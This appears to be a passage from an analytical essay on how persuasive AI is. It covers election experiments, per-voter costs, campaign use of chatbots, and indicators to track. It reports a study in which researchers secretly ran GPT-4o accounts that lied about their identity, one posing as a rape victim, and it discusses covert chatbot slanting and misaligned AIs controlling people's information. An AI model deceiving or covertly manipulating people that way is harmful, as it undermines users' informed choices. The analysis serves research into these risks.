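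Studies tied to real elections have found larger effects, again among people who agreed to take part. Simon describes experiments from the US, Canada and Poland in which conversations with an AI changed candidate preferences more than video advertisements usually do. David Rand, one of the researchers, puts the effect at three to four times that of a standard political advertisement in Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026). *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also reports sizable effects on political behaviour, which makes it less likely that participants merely give the answers they think researchers want. It would still be necessary to get people to talk to the AI in the first place.

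Simon also cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that includes the cost of reaching people. Persuading one voter would cost $48 to $75 with AI and $100 with traditional methods. The saving is useful for a campaign, but far smaller than the fall in the cost of writing a message. If the cost of reaching people stays the same, a model that is 10% more persuasive, about a year's gain on the trend, would lower the AI cost only to about $44 to $68.

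### Ability or use?

Linch places current AI between an average person and an average professional at persuasion. This is lower than the experiments suggest, because Linch gives more weight to how little AI persuasion seems to have achieved in the world. Linch also defines persuasion more broadly, to include getting attention, building relationships and influencing large groups, as well as winning over someone who is already listening.

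Much of the disagreement comes from how persuasion is defined. Low response rates are direct evidence of a weakness if persuasion includes getting people to listen, but they are irrelevant to a model's ability if it means only changing the mind of a willing listener. The compute trend measures only this narrower skill, so it can't show whether models are getting better at the broader one.

Linch also gives a reason to think that experiments underestimate how persuasive models are. In OpenAI's own tests, contractors rated GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th percentile of human posts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. When researchers from Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on the same forum, the accounts reached about the 98th percentile for actually changing minds. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the contractors judged the quality of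 arguments, while forum members reported whether their views had changed. The secret accounts also lied about who they were, and one pretended to be a rape victim. Linch thinks this makes the study more realistic, because people with bad intentions would lie too. However, people use the forum because they want to hear counterarguments, so the study provides little evidence about whether models can get people's attention.

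Another reply to the sceptics is that the use of AI lags behind its abilities. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found less than $50,000 of spending on AI advertisements in the 2024 election cycle, according to IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026). By early September 2026, the figure in Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) was 1,600 times as high, though some of the growth may come from better detection. AI conversations with voters are at an earlier stage. Javaid (2026), in *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, describes bots that learn to sound like a candidate and text voters as the latest campaign tool. In CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), a congressional candidate who is "personally pretty against AI" explains why his team uses them anyway. Because campaigns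 have so little experience with these bots, they may get better at finding people who will reply.

People may also start the conversation themselves, so the chatbot doesn't have to get their attention. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) found that 8% of US adults were asking chatbots for election information in October 2026, although about half use chatbots for something. Of those, 40% wanted suggestions on how to vote, or about 3% of all adults. One voter in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT, which told him that it shouldn't try to manipulate his views. Ordinary chatbots are therefore not deliberately using the persuasive ability that the experiments measure, but they could still influence such voters through the facts they select.

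Influence of that kind would be hard to detect. If a company slanted its chatbot, which half of all adults used, and moved each user by 1 point, as in the eight-week experiment, opinion across the whole population would shift by half a point. Polls would miss a shift that small, but it could decide a very close vote. The lack of visible effects is therefore good evidence only against large covert influence.

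*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* raises the more distant possibility that AI could control most of the information that people and their friends see. People could then no longer protect themselves by withholding their attention, because they would be unable to avoid the AI. This argument concerns systems that are much more powerful than today's chatbots and in a different position, and neither the compute slope nor the midterm elections can test it. Tadepalli excludes this case and considers only direct communication.

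### Signs to watch

A gain of 1.1 points is hard to detect. If opinion changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, comparing two models released a year apart would take about 5,300 people per model, by the rule in the section on data. For models released three years apart, the expected difference is 3.3 points, and about 600 people per model would be enough. Retesting a few older models every two or three years is therefore a better use of money than testing every new release.

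| Measure | Latest figure | Faster progress than the trend | Slower progress than the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between commercial models released three years apart, with the same prompt | No direct test | More than 6 points | Less than 1 point |
| Lead over coached debaters at equal speed and length | 0.0 points | Several points | Still zero with much larger models |
| Share of voters who reply to a campaign's chatbot | 1.7% in one campaign | 5% or more in many campaigns | A decline as the novelty wears off |
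| Effect of eight weeks of covert arguments | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.1 or more | No detectable effect in a larger study |
| Adults who ask chatbots about an election | 8% | A quarter or more by 2028 | Little change by 2028 |

The thresholds are rough judgements. The top two rows concern ability and the others concern influence, and the two could diverge. For example, models might stop getting more persuasive but still gain influence because many more people ask them how to vote.

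Progress in reasoning about other minds would be convincing if models became more accurate on both false-belief stories and their true-belief controls, and then made better choices in games where they have to act on what a partner knows. For conversation, a convincing sign would be that people choose a new model over an old one after weeks of use, when they have had time to notice the new model's repeated phrases and bad advice.
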